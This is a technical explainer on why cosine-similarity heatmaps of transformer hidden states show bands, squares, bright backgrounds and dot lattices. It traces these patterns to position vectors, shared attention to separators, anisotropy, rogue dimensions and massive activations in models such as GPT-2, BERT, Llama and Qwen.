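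The size of this effect on the map depends on how long the position vectors are relative to the token embeddings. Yedidia also reports that GPT-2's token embeddings lie mostly outside the three positional dimensions, so the position vectors and token embeddings are close to orthogonal. If the position vector is half as long as the token embedding, the formula for a shared component gives a cosine of about 0.2 for two unrelated words at neighbouring positions.

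The positional component of the activations lasts well beyond the embedding layer. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran 128 book passages through GPT-2 and averaged the hidden states at each position over the passages and the middle layers. The helix formed by the positional embeddings was still clearly visible in these averages.

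### What changes with rotary encoding

Llama models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A head compares these vectors to set its attention weights, so any positional band in a Llama model has to come from the attention layers.

Position does enter the hidden states this way. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged the states at each position over 32,000 texts, which cancels most of the content and leaves a position vector. After the first layer of a 1.1-billion-parameter rotary model, only about the first four positions had distinct vectors, and the vectors for later positions were nearly alike. By the seventh layer, the vectors had spread apart across all positions. The first-layer result also held for Llama 3 8B, Yi 9B and Qwen1.5 7B.

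The first few tokens seem to anchor the position vectors of later tokens. When Dong and colleagues removed the position-specific part of what attention passes on from the first four tokens, the position vectors beyond position 256 had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with the originals. Removing the same part from tokens 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.99.

These position vectors are separate from the averaging effect. With perfectly even attention, the average over many texts would be the same vector at every position, leaving no positional signal of this kind. Each text would still have the √(k/m) wedge, because neighbouring positions average the same words. Subtracting the average state for each position therefore removes the position vectors but leaves the wedge.

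Ning and colleagues found that early positions in LLaMA 7B form a long tail leading into a dense cloud of late positions. We would expect this pattern if late positions share nearly all their context, but Ning and colleagues note that the plots can't separate this effect from the effect of rotary encoding.

Similarity need not fall steadily as tokens get further apart. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) filled the context of Llama 4 Scout with 64 copies of the same 2,048-token block and compared the last content token of each copy. These tokens had the same embedding, but their states drifted apart from layer to layer, and more distant copies were not always less similar. Huber and colleagues attribute the drift to rotary encoding. However, position affects rotary attention scores only through the distance between two tokens, so the copies would have identical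 states if each could attend only to itself and the arithmetic were exact. Something else must have contributed, such as attention to earlier copies or rounding errors.

### How shared attention draws squares

Overlapping averages and position vectors produce gradual changes in brightness. Squares with sharp edges can arise when the tokens of one segment all attend to the same source. In trained models that source is often a separator, since separators are common attention sinks.

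Every token that attends to a source receives a multiple of the same value vector, which becomes a shared component. Suppose a token gives a share a of its attention to a separator with value vector v, and the rest of its attention yields an unrelated vector u of the same length. The head's output is av + (1 − a)u, and the cosine between two such tokens is

a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

This is 0.16 when the separator gets 30% of the attention, 0.5 when it gets half and 0.94 when it gets 80%.

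In the running example, suppose each token in "red blue red" gives 80% of its attention to the bar at position 4, and each token in "five nine five" gives 80% to the bar at position 8. If the two bars have orthogonal value vectors, the heatmap of the head's outputs has two squares, at positions 5 to 7 and 9 to 11, with cosines of about 0.94 within each group and close to 0 between the two groups. The squares would be the same if the groups followed the rule A B B or no rule.

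The squares merge if the bars have the same value vector, as they do in the first layer of a rotary model, where every bar has the same embedding. Both groups of words then receive the same component, and the cells comparing words across groups are as bright as those comparing words within a group. The squares also merge if all the words attend to a single bar. Separate squares therefore appear only if different segments attend to different separators and those separators have different value vectors.

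The length of the value vector matters as much as the amount of attention. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* found that sinks have value vectors close to zero. If v is a tenth as long as u, the cosine is only 0.14 even when the separator gets 80% of the attention. Adding the head's output to the residual stream can also weaken the square. If the rest of each state is five times as long as v or u and unrelated between tokens, the cosine of 0.94 drops to about 0.02.

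Some heads do have a lasting effect of this kind. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, examined a head in layer 3 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a prompt with two sinks. They reduced the head's outputs to a few main dimensions and coloured each token by its values on those dimensions. The tokens grouped by the sink they attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in the residual stream at layer 17. The paper plots these groups without reporting cosines, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how bright a square would be.

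Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that averages the numbers after a separator. It represents a number x as (x, −1), and the separator's value vector adds a large constant, or tag, to the second coordinate of every later token. The numbers 3 and −3 start with a cosine of −0.8. If the tag is 30, they become (3, 29) and (−3, 29), with a cosine of 0.98. The second layer uses the tag to restrict the average to the numbers after the separator. A square can therefore reflect a division that the model uses, but readers can infer almost nothing about the segment's contents from the square's brightness.

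The evidence that Phi-3 uses the tags is indirect. Zhang and colleagues compressed the model by 50% with several methods and gave it up to five worked examples in a knowledge test. Versions that had lost some of the sinks gained less from the examples, but the compression may also have damaged other things the model needs in order to learn from them.

Position information can also come to reflect which sentence a token belongs to. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) trained a six-layer encoder that keeps position and meaning in separate parts of the state. In the positional part, tokens from the same sentence moved closer together with depth, and the sentences moved apart. Encoders with rotary encoding retained this structure only weakly. An ordinary encoder with learned position vectors retained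 it but lost most of it in the final layer, so the squares that sentences form in such an encoder's middle-layer heatmaps could come partly from position.

### Sentence squares in BERT

Halevi and colleagues looked for a link between separators and squares in BERT, using inputs of 128 tokens. In the first layers, attention was scattered and most often targeted the start marker. In the middle layers it gathered along the diagonal, and in the last layers it fell mainly on full stops and commas. The similarity between head outputs went through comparable stages, first spread across the map, then concentrated near the diagonal, and finally extended over tokens within the same sentence.

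They took the borders of the squares from the attention map, not the similarity map. They summed each column of the attention map, kept the columns whose sums were above a threshold, and drew those positions as lines on both axes of the similarity map. One version of the figure then averages the values inside each rectangle, which gives every rectangle a uniform colour and sharp edges whether or not the original values change abruptly there. Before averaging, the high values were scattered points, most often in the squares along the diagonal.

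For each head, most of the highest similarity values involved one token, which differed from text to text. Halevi and colleagues interpret this as the head specialising in that token. Because the values are raw dot products, a single output vector with a large norm would produce the same result. They did not report cosine similarities, which could distinguish between the two explanations.

They also found that more than 33% of the high-similarity pairs lay within one sentence. Because each input contained three or four sentences, they concluded that the preference was learned. But 33% is roughly the figure for pairs chosen at random from the whole text, and most heads favoured pairs that were close together, which are more likely to share a sentence. If the sentences are 32 tokens long, two tokens 8 positions apart are in the same sentence 75% of the time. A plain band along the diagonal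 could therefore exceed 33%. A fairer test would compare pairs within a sentence with pairs the same distance apart that cross a full stop.

BERT has no causal mask, so overlapping averages of earlier tokens can't explain these squares. Shared attention to separators might, but Halevi and colleagues did not test this. If a separator's column in the attention map is evenly bright, every token takes in the same amount of that separator's value vector, and the whole similarity map brightens. Squares would appear only if tokens attended more to the separators of their own sentence. One could check this by subtracting the separators' contributions from the head outputs and redrawing the map. The squares should fade if shared attention is the cause.

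## How a shared offset and a few large coordinates brighten the whole map

In many trained transformers, the hidden states of unrelated words point in similar directions, even when the words come from different texts. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. On a similarity map, anisotropy raises every cell, so ordinary pairs look like strong matches and the differences between pairs shrink.

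### How an offset compresses the scale

Suppose every state in a layer is the sum of one fixed offset, a vector of length s, and a remainder of length 1 that depends on the token and its context. If the remainders are orthogonal to the offset and two of them have a cosine of r with each other, the cosine of the full states is

cos = (s² + r) / (s² + 1)

With an offset of length 3, two tokens score 0.90 if their remainders are unrelated, 0.95 if their remainders have a cosine of 0.5, and 1 if their remainders are identical. The scores of unrelated and clearly related pairs therefore differ by only 0.05.

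If b is the cosine of unrelated tokens, the same formula becomes

cos = b + (1 − b) r,  so  r = (cos − b) / (1 − b)

A cell at 0.95 therefore means r = 0.5 against a background of 0.90, but r = 0.94 against a background of 0.20.

This conversion works only if the remainders have equal lengths. If two states have remainders of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5, their full cosine is (9 + 2) / 13, or 0.85. An unrelated pair with remainders of length 1 has a full cosine of 0.90. The less related pair therefore gets the brighter cell, and changing the colour scale cannot fix this.

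A high average cosine always means that the states share a direction. If you scale each state to length 1 and average the results, the squared length of that average equals the mean cosine over all pairs, including each state with itself. Machina and Mercer (2024) used this equality in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* to avoid comparing every pair of tokens from 425 million sentences. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure, the length of the average state divided by the average length of the states. In the example with an offset of 3, this ratio is 3/√10, or about 0.95, and its square is the background of 0.90.

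A low average cosine is harder to interpret. If half the states have an offset of length 3 and the other half have the opposite offset, unrelated pairs score 0.90 within each half and −0.90 across the halves. The average is close to zero, but the map has a strong pattern of light and dark cells.

### From a narrow cone to separate clusters

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared random words in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. The average cosine similarity between words was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the states as lying in a narrow cone.

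This background can reverse the meaning of a high score. If a word's states in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95, but random words in the same layer average 0.99, the word's states are less alike than those of random words. Ethayarajh therefore calculated a separate baseline for each layer and subtracted it. After this adjustment, words from the same GPT-2 sentence were about as similar as words drawn at random, so you can learn almost nothing about a sentence from the overall brightness of its GPT-2 map.

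Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found separate clusters and low-dimensional surfaces within the cone. They argued that the states are isotropic, or evenly spread over all directions, once we take this structure into account. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) adds that different clusters can have different dominant directions. Removing each cluster's dominant directions made the states more isotropic than removing directions calculated from all the states.

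Clusters can also create patterns on the map. If two clusters have orthogonal offsets of length 3, unrelated tokens score 0.90 within a cluster and 0 across clusters. A prompt that alternates between the clusters produces a checkerboard, and a prompt that moves from one to the other produces two squares. Either could look as if the model has recognized a pattern, although the clusters may separate something as simple as punctuation from words.

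Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, show that strict isotropy is incompatible with clusters, so a model that groups its tokens must spread them somewhat unevenly. Whether the unevenness increases with depth depends on how it is measured. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that average cosine doesn't truly measure isotropy and proposes a score that is 1 for a perfectly even spread. GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT all scored below 0.18, with no significant decrease from early to late layers. For a similarity map, the relevant result is still Ethayarajh's finding that average cosine increases with depth, because the map is made of cosines.

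### Where the offset comes from

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) describes an early explanation that attributes the shared offset to rare tokens. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's output vector with the final hidden state. Each training step moves the correct token's vector towards the hidden state and all the others away from it. Rare tokens are hardly ever correct, so their vectors keep moving away and drift in a common direction. In many models the output vectors are also the input embeddings, so the drift affects the first map too.

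Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) showed in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that this explanation is incomplete. If the hidden state is h and the model gives token i probability pᵢ, plain gradient descent moves that token's vector by (1 − pᵢ)h if it is the correct token and by −pᵢh otherwise, up to a common factor. The probabilities add up to 1, so these moves cancel and the average embedding doesn't change.

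Most language models instead use the optimiser Adam, which divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. The embedding of a token that is 100 times rarer therefore moves about 10 times as far for the same gradient. The updates to different tokens no longer cancel, so the whole set of embeddings shifts.

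To test this, they trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters with a version of Adam that uses the same divisor for every token's embedding. With standard Adam, the length of the average embedding was 63% to 82% of the embeddings' average length. With the modified version, it was 1% to 3%. This is strong evidence about the cause of the offset in embeddings, but it doesn't show that the offset in later layers has the same cause.

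Godey and colleagues found anisotropy in models where rare word fragments can't be the whole explanation. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes had high average cosine similarity in at least one layer. In the speech models they tested, the average was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were also anisotropic in some layers, but most convolutional networks were not.

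They also passed random embeddings through a single untrained BERT layer. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs, whatever offset they added beforehand. Larger offsets also made attention sharper, focusing it on fewer tokens. In checkpoints from BERT's training, the average queries and keys drifted along parallel directions as attention sharpened. Training may favour sharp attention and create the offset as a side effect, but these observations don't establish which comes first.

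In some of these models, including GPT-2, the average cosine was not significantly correlated with the length of the average state. A high average cosine still implies a shared direction, but the length of the average state also depends on the lengths of the individual states, which change from layer to layer.

Machina and Mercer offer a counterexample to the claim that transformers are inherently anisotropic. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, the average cosine after the final normalisation was only 0.14. The larger Pythia models have separate input and output vectors, which may make them more isotropic. But GPT-NeoX-20B also has separate vectors, and its output vectors were clearly less isotropic.

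The final normalisation seems to matter. In the more isotropic Pythia models, the vector it adds at every position was short relative to its learned weights. In the 70-million-parameter model, both the vector and the weights grew during training as isotropy fell.

The counterexample applies only to the end of the network. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average cosine was high in the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last transformer layer and the final normalisation. A heatmap of a middle layer of Pythia will therefore still have a bright background.

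### Splitting the cosine into coordinates

An offset could be spread over all of a state's coordinates or lie almost entirely in one. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, distinguished these cases by writing the cosine as a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

They averaged each coordinate's term over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia and divided it by the average cosine to get the share of the expected similarity that the coordinate contributes. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

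In two layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one coordinate accounted for 99.0% and 99.6% of the expected similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's final layer, the largest one had an average value of 180, while the other 767 coordinates averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Those 767 coordinates form a vector of length 21, so if the largest coordinate were always 180, the background similarity would be 0.99. The measured average similarity was 0.88 because the largest coordinate varies a lot between tokens.

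A coordinate with the same large value in every state makes the whole map brighter, while the other coordinates determine which cells stand out. If the large value varies between states, that coordinate can also determine which cells stand out.

To separate these effects, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate with the largest share, recalculated the cosines, and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

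| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share of largest coordinate | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 0.967 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT | 10 | 0.40 | 81.7% | 0.119 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.88 | 97.3% | 0.028 |

In layer 11 of BERT and layer 12 of XLNet, one coordinate dominates similarity, and the other 767 explain less than 5% of the variation. If we redrew either map without the dominant coordinate, mostly different token pairs would stand out.

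Sometimes the problem shows only after several coordinates are removed. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates each contribute about 27% of the expected similarity. Removing one leaves r² at 0.967, but removing all three lowers it to 0.352. (The published r² values for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, so one set may be a copying error.) Early layers are often less affected. In XLNet, for example, r² stays above 0.98 up to layer 4.

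After removing the five largest coordinates, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models. They also repeated Ethayarajh's comparison of the same word in different contexts. In GPT-2 and XLNet, occurrences of the same word looked no more alike than random words until these coordinates were removed, after which they were clearly more similar. The original states did contain information about the word, but a few coordinates had kept it from affecting the cosine much.

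### What the large coordinates respond to

Rogue dimensions often have distinctive values at full stops and at the first position of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the states at the first positions of different passages had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, the average for tokens elsewhere was 0.56.

A coordinate of this kind can draw stripes and a grid. In the earlier example of a stripe, one state held three times as much of the shared component as the others. If a rogue dimension does the same at every full stop, a full stop still scores 0.67 with an ordinary token, but it scores 0.90 with another full stop. The map has a bright stripe at each full stop and a brighter dot wherever two stripes cross, so it appears to divide the text into sentences even though the coordinate only marks punctuation.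 (Massive activations, the extreme values found at a few token positions, are a different phenomenon.)

A coordinate can dominate the cosine even when it has little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT.

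Removing a rogue dimension often had more effect than removing an ordinary coordinate, but the rogue dimensions' influence on the predictions was far smaller than their share of the cosine similarity. A map dominated by them therefore poorly reflects the information the model uses.

Machina and Mercer point out that rogue dimensions depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the whole space leaves every cosine unchanged but changes how much each coordinate contributes to it. If we rotated the space so that XLNet's dominant direction lay equally along all 768 axes, the map would look the same and no coordinate would stand out. An offset can therefore dominate a map even if a search through individual coordinates finds nothing unusual.

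### Measurements in recent models

High background similarity is still common. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 language models with text in ten languages. At the layer where each model's languages seemed to share the most structure, the average cosine similarity between random hidden states ranged from 0.86 in the smallest BLOOM model to 0.99 in several others, including Qwen3 8B and SmolLM3 3B.

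If the background similarity is 0.99, a pair whose remainders have a cosine of 0.5 has an overall cosine of 0.995. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose only values from 0.99 to 1 are 0.992, 0.996 and 1. Rounding the cosines to this format would erase most of the remaining differences and could create sharp steps between neighbouring cells.

Two models with the same background can still have very different states. Holmström and colleagues counted the directions needed to capture 98% of the variation around the average state. OPT 6.7B and Qwen3 8B both had an average cosine of 0.99, but the count was 3,477 for OPT and only two for Qwen3. The faint differences on an OPT map may therefore reflect thousands of directions, while those on a Qwen3 map could come mostly from two.

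Those two directions can miss information that the state contains. In layers of this kind, a simple classifier using only the directions with 98% of the variation identified a token's language no better than chance, while one using the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. A map could therefore show no grouping by language even though the language is easy to read from the states.

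Anisotropy doesn't seem to have harmed these models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had some of the highest average cosines and were also the best at applying what they learned from English training examples to other languages. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the average random cosine alongside any similarity score.

The background also changes between layers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that average similarity in most of the Llama models it tested was fairly stable in the middle layers and rose again towards the end, but dropped at the end of the larger Pythia models. A change in brightness from one layer's map to the next may therefore come from the background alone.

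*Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme example from Mamba, a state-space model rather than a transformer. On a heatmap of Mamba's final internal states for ten unrelated sentences, on topics from cats to quantum mechanics, the mean cosine similarity was 0.9999, with a standard deviation of 0.00004. When the researchers instead averaged the network's token outputs for each sentence, the mean cosine similarity fell to 0.45 and the standard deviation rose to 0.33. A uniformly bright map can therefore result from the choice of vectors, even if the network distinguishes the inputs well.

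Over the 12 steps of the model in *TextNCA*, the cells for "Berlin" and "Germany" and for "Paris" and "France" both became brighter, but only the first pair became more similar relative to the background. The cosine of "Berlin" and "Germany" rose from 0.71 to 0.85, while the median for arbitrary pairs rose from 0.22 to 0.43. With these medians as b in the formula above, r rises from 0.63 to 0.74 for "Berlin" and "Germany" but falls from 0.33 to 0.25 for "Paris" and "France".

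*TextNCA* also reports that the cosine similarity between "Paris" and "Berlin" rose from 0.54 to a peak of 0.75, and takes this as evidence that the model aligns words by their place in the construction. Part of that increase comes from the rise in background similarity. Both words also name capital cities, and they were already fairly similar at the embedding, before the model processed any context. To separate role from meaning, the prompt would need words in the same place that are not both cities.

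## Why some separators look identical in the middle layers

In the middle layers of many language models, the hidden states of some separators have a cosine similarity close to 1 with one another and with the first token of the prompt. These states all contain the same few extremely large values, which largely determine the cosine similarity. Unlike a rogue dimension, which can affect most tokens, these values occur at only a few positions, so they produce dots and stripes on the heatmap without changing the rest of it.

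### Massive activations and attention sinks

Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They loosely define a massive activation as a value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. A token whose hidden state contains massive activations is a spike token.

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations occupy two fixed coordinates out of 4,096. Across 100 texts, the two largest values averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. The standard deviations of those two values were 141 and 83, so they hardly depended on the text.

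Sun, Chen and colleagues then changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while replacing them with their averages left it at 69%. The model depends on these values, but they contain almost no information about the particular prompt, so two separators can match because of them even when they come from unrelated texts.

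Spike tokens are often also attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards most attention goes to the tokens that carry them.

Which tokens spike depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does, whichever word it is. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline also spikes. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, Sun, Chen and colleagues found spikes at the first token, at several kinds of separator including commas, and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". They suggest that a model can store a constant at such tokens with little loss because the tokens carry little meaning.

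### How a separator becomes a spike token

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the spikes form in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention part applies the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns the token's state towards one direction, the trigger direction. In each of seven models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary spiked when placed first but rarely spiked at later positions.

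A full stop in the middle of a prompt can attend to everything before it, but in the early layers many heads attend mostly to the full stop itself. Its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the learned weights of the normalisation step, so it comes out of that step longer than other tokens. This leads the heads to favour it over the preceding text. The full stop therefore goes through almost the same computation as a first token, and its state turns towards the same trigger direction. (Late copies in a very long run of one token also resemble a first token, and trigger the same neurons.)

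An early feed-forward block then amplifies the match. These blocks multiply two linear functions of their normalised input h. For spike tokens, the output in each affected coordinate k is approximately

y_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)²

Here s is a unit vector in the trigger direction, and λ_k is a constant that depends on the block's weights. Normalisation gives h a length of √d, so (s·h)² equals d times the squared cosine between s and h. At d = 4,096, this averages 1 for a random direction but reaches 1,024 for a cosine of 0.5. Squaring therefore produces a far larger output for the few tokens that align closely with s than for the rest.

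The formula also explains why the spikes are so similar. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so the ratio between any two of them is λ₁/λ₂ for every token. A weaker match gives a shorter spike in the same direction. Measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues fit this. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes in one layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to one spike token and the last two to another, the ratios are 1.69 and 1.68, although the second spike is less than a third as long.

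Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the states of different spike tokens in Llama 2 7B. The cosine similarities between these states varied before the amplifying block and approached 1.0 after it.

The spike then stays in the residual stream because the values that the middle layers add to the affected coordinates are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the spike by adding large values of the opposite sign.

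| Model | Number of layers | Where the spike appears | Where it is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 4 | Layers 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | Layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 5 | Layers 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 7 | Layer 40 |

The spike also explains the attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, normalisation scales the two large values to about 55 and −32 and shrinks a typical value to about 0.004. The next attention layer therefore receives nearly the same vector at every spike token and computes nearly the same key from it. Spike tokens become sinks in the heads where other tokens' queries match this key.

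Researchers still disagree about the details of the amplification. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines six models from four families, reports that an assumption behind a 2026 explanation of massive activations holds in only a few models. But it too traces the spikes to a feed-forward block, so the disagreement matters little for reading a heatmap.

### Stability across prompts and layers

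Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, tested how much the spike depends on the input. They ran Qwen3-4B on questions, mathematics, logic problems and open-ended text, ranging from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. The first token always spiked at layer 7. Its activation vector then kept nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, even across different inputs.

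Removing the feed-forward part of layer 7 did not stop large values from appearing, but they faded in later layers. Without the normalisation before it, the spike persisted but was much smaller. The feed-forward part therefore seems to be the main source of the spike, and the normalisation affects its size.

Shi and colleagues studied first tokens, not separators. But if a spiking separator's state nearly matches the first token's state in the same prompt, and first tokens match across prompts, then spiking separators from unrelated prompts should also match. For example, the same bright dot would appear where a newline in a recipe is compared with a newline in a list of animals.

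The last layers are less predictable. In Qwen3-4B, the first token spiked again in the final two layers, and Shi and colleagues do not explain why.

### From two large values to dots and stripes

The numbers for LLaMA2-7B are enough to predict the map. The two large values form a vector of length

√(2,557² + 1,507²) ≈ 2,968

If the other 4,094 coordinates all have the median magnitude of 0.2, they form a vector of length 0.2 × √4,094, or about 13. The spike is then about 228 times as long as the rest of the state. With s = 228, the formula for a shared component gives a cosine of about 0.99998.

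The rest of the state is probably longer than 13, because some coordinates are well above the median. But even a length of 100 would give a cosine of 0.999. The map would still show the spike tokens as identical even if they differed completely in all their other coordinates.

An ordinary token has typical values in the two spike coordinates. If these are about 0.2, the token's component along the spike direction is at most 0.27. Its total length is 13, so its cosine similarity with a spike token is at most about 0.02. Each spike token therefore has a row and a column of values near zero in the heatmap, except where it meets another spike token.

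On a map where ordinary tokens have cosines of 0.3 or 0.5 with one another, the rows and columns of spike tokens appear as dark stripes with bright dots where they cross. If the ordinary tokens are also nearly orthogonal to one another, the stripes blend into the background and only the dots stand out. In a prompt of T tokens, m spike tokens produce m(m − 1) bright cells off the diagonal and 2m(T − m) dark cells in the stripes.

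*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) includes a similarity heatmap for layer 5 of a Llama model adapted to transcribe speech from sound and video. The sink tokens at positions 0, 20 and 21 have very high cosine similarity with one another and are orthogonal to all the other tokens. The later sinks align with the first token from layer 2 onwards.

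The stripes may become lighter with depth. In Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, *OrthoRank* found that the first token's normalised state barely changed after the spike appeared, while the states of other tokens gradually turned towards it. So a dark stripe that fades over the middle layers is not evidence that the model is connecting the first word with the rest of the prompt.

Other ways of comparing states exaggerate the spike. On a map of raw dot products, a cell comparing two spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B would have a value of about 8.8 million, compared with at most 169 for two ordinary states of length 13. On a linear colour scale, almost nothing but the spike would be visible.

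Averaging the states of a whole prompt causes a related problem. In a ten-token average, one spike contributes a vector of length 297, and the other nine tokens together contribute at most about 12, so any two such averages have a cosine above 0.99. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in comparisons of word pairs. Averages over all tokens had a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones, until the researchers left out the first position.

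### The running example in different models

Suppose each bar in "dog cat dog | red blue red | five nine five |" is a newline instead, since Sun, Chen and colleagues don't include the vertical bar in their list of separators. The newlines are at positions 4, 8 and 12, and there is no start marker. In the last row of the table, we assume that every newline spikes.

| Where the model spikes | Spike positions | Bright cells off the diagonal | Dark cells |
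|---|---|---|---|
| First token only, as in LLaMA2-13B | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| First token and first newline, as in LLaMA2-7B | 1 and 4 | 2 | 40 |
| First token and every newline, as is possible in Phi-2 | 1, 4, 8 and 12 | 12 | 64 |

If only the first token spikes, the map has one dark row and one dark column. The first "dog" is then almost orthogonal to the second, so the map hides their match, while the two "reds" and the two "fives" can still look alike. The first group differs only because it contains the first token, but a reader might conclude that the model detected the repetition only from the second group onwards, perhaps because it needed one example to infer the rule.

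In LLaMA2-7B, the first newline matches the first "dog" but not the other two newlines, because this model's activations usually spike at only one separator. All three newlines are the same token and do the same job, so a reader could mistake the mismatch for a sign that the model treats the end of the first group differently.

If every newline spikes, the map has bright dots wherever the rows and columns of positions 1, 4, 8 and 12 cross. The dots would be in the same places if the groups followed the rule A B B or contained random words, so they don't show that the model has recognized the pattern. This case is the easiest to mistake for recognition because the dots mark the end of every group. The first "dog", at position 1, also produces dots, although it is not a separator and does not end a group.

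The regular lattice may not extend across the whole of a long prompt. In Mixtral inputs of 4,096 tokens, most spike tokens were in the early part. A map could therefore show identical separators at the top left and ordinary ones further down, even if the groups never changed.

Whether the dots appear depends on the layer as well as the model. In LLaMA2-7B, they should be visible from the output of layer 2 to that of layer 30, so they would be present at layer 15 but not at layers 1 or 32. This pattern occurs even when the prompt contains no groups, so it isn't evidence that the model finds the groups, uses them and then moves on to predicting the next word.

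### Start markers and the conflicting reports on Mistral

Sun, Chen and colleagues left the beginning-of-sequence token out of their main tests. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) compared prompts with and without it and found that it can change which separators spike.

The test text was "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In Mistral-7B without the marker, only the first full stop spiked. With the marker at the start, the marker spiked and the first full stop no longer did. When the marker came after the first full stop, both spiked.

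These results differ from those of Sun, Chen and colleagues, who list the first token, separators and weak words as spike tokens in Mistral-7B. Part of the difference may come from the prompts. The test sentence contains neither "and" nor "of", so it can't show whether those words spike. A token on the list also may not spike every time it appears. In LLaMA2-70B, for example, the token "2" spiked only in certain contexts, such as dates.

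The disagreement about the first token is harder to resolve because neither group used the marker in the relevant tests. Oh and colleagues are also inconsistent about attention. They write that the first position does not become a sink in Mistral, but elsewhere they list "Summer" as one of its sinks. Together, the two studies support only the conclusion that separators can spike in Mistral when the marker is absent.

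On the running example with newlines, the results of Oh and colleagues would predict a single dark stripe at position 4 if the marker is absent. If the marker is present, the stripe moves to it and all three newlines look ordinary. The list by Sun, Chen and colleagues would allow a full lattice. One tokeniser setting could therefore give very different maps for the same model and words.

Other models respond to the marker differently:

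- In Llama 2 7B, the marker takes over the spike from the first word, but the first full stop keeps its own.
- In Llama 3 8B, full stops do not spike, but the marker does wherever it is placed.
- In the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, no token spikes unless the marker is present.
- In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, some coordinates are large at every token when the marker is absent, which is closer to a rogue dimension than to a spike.

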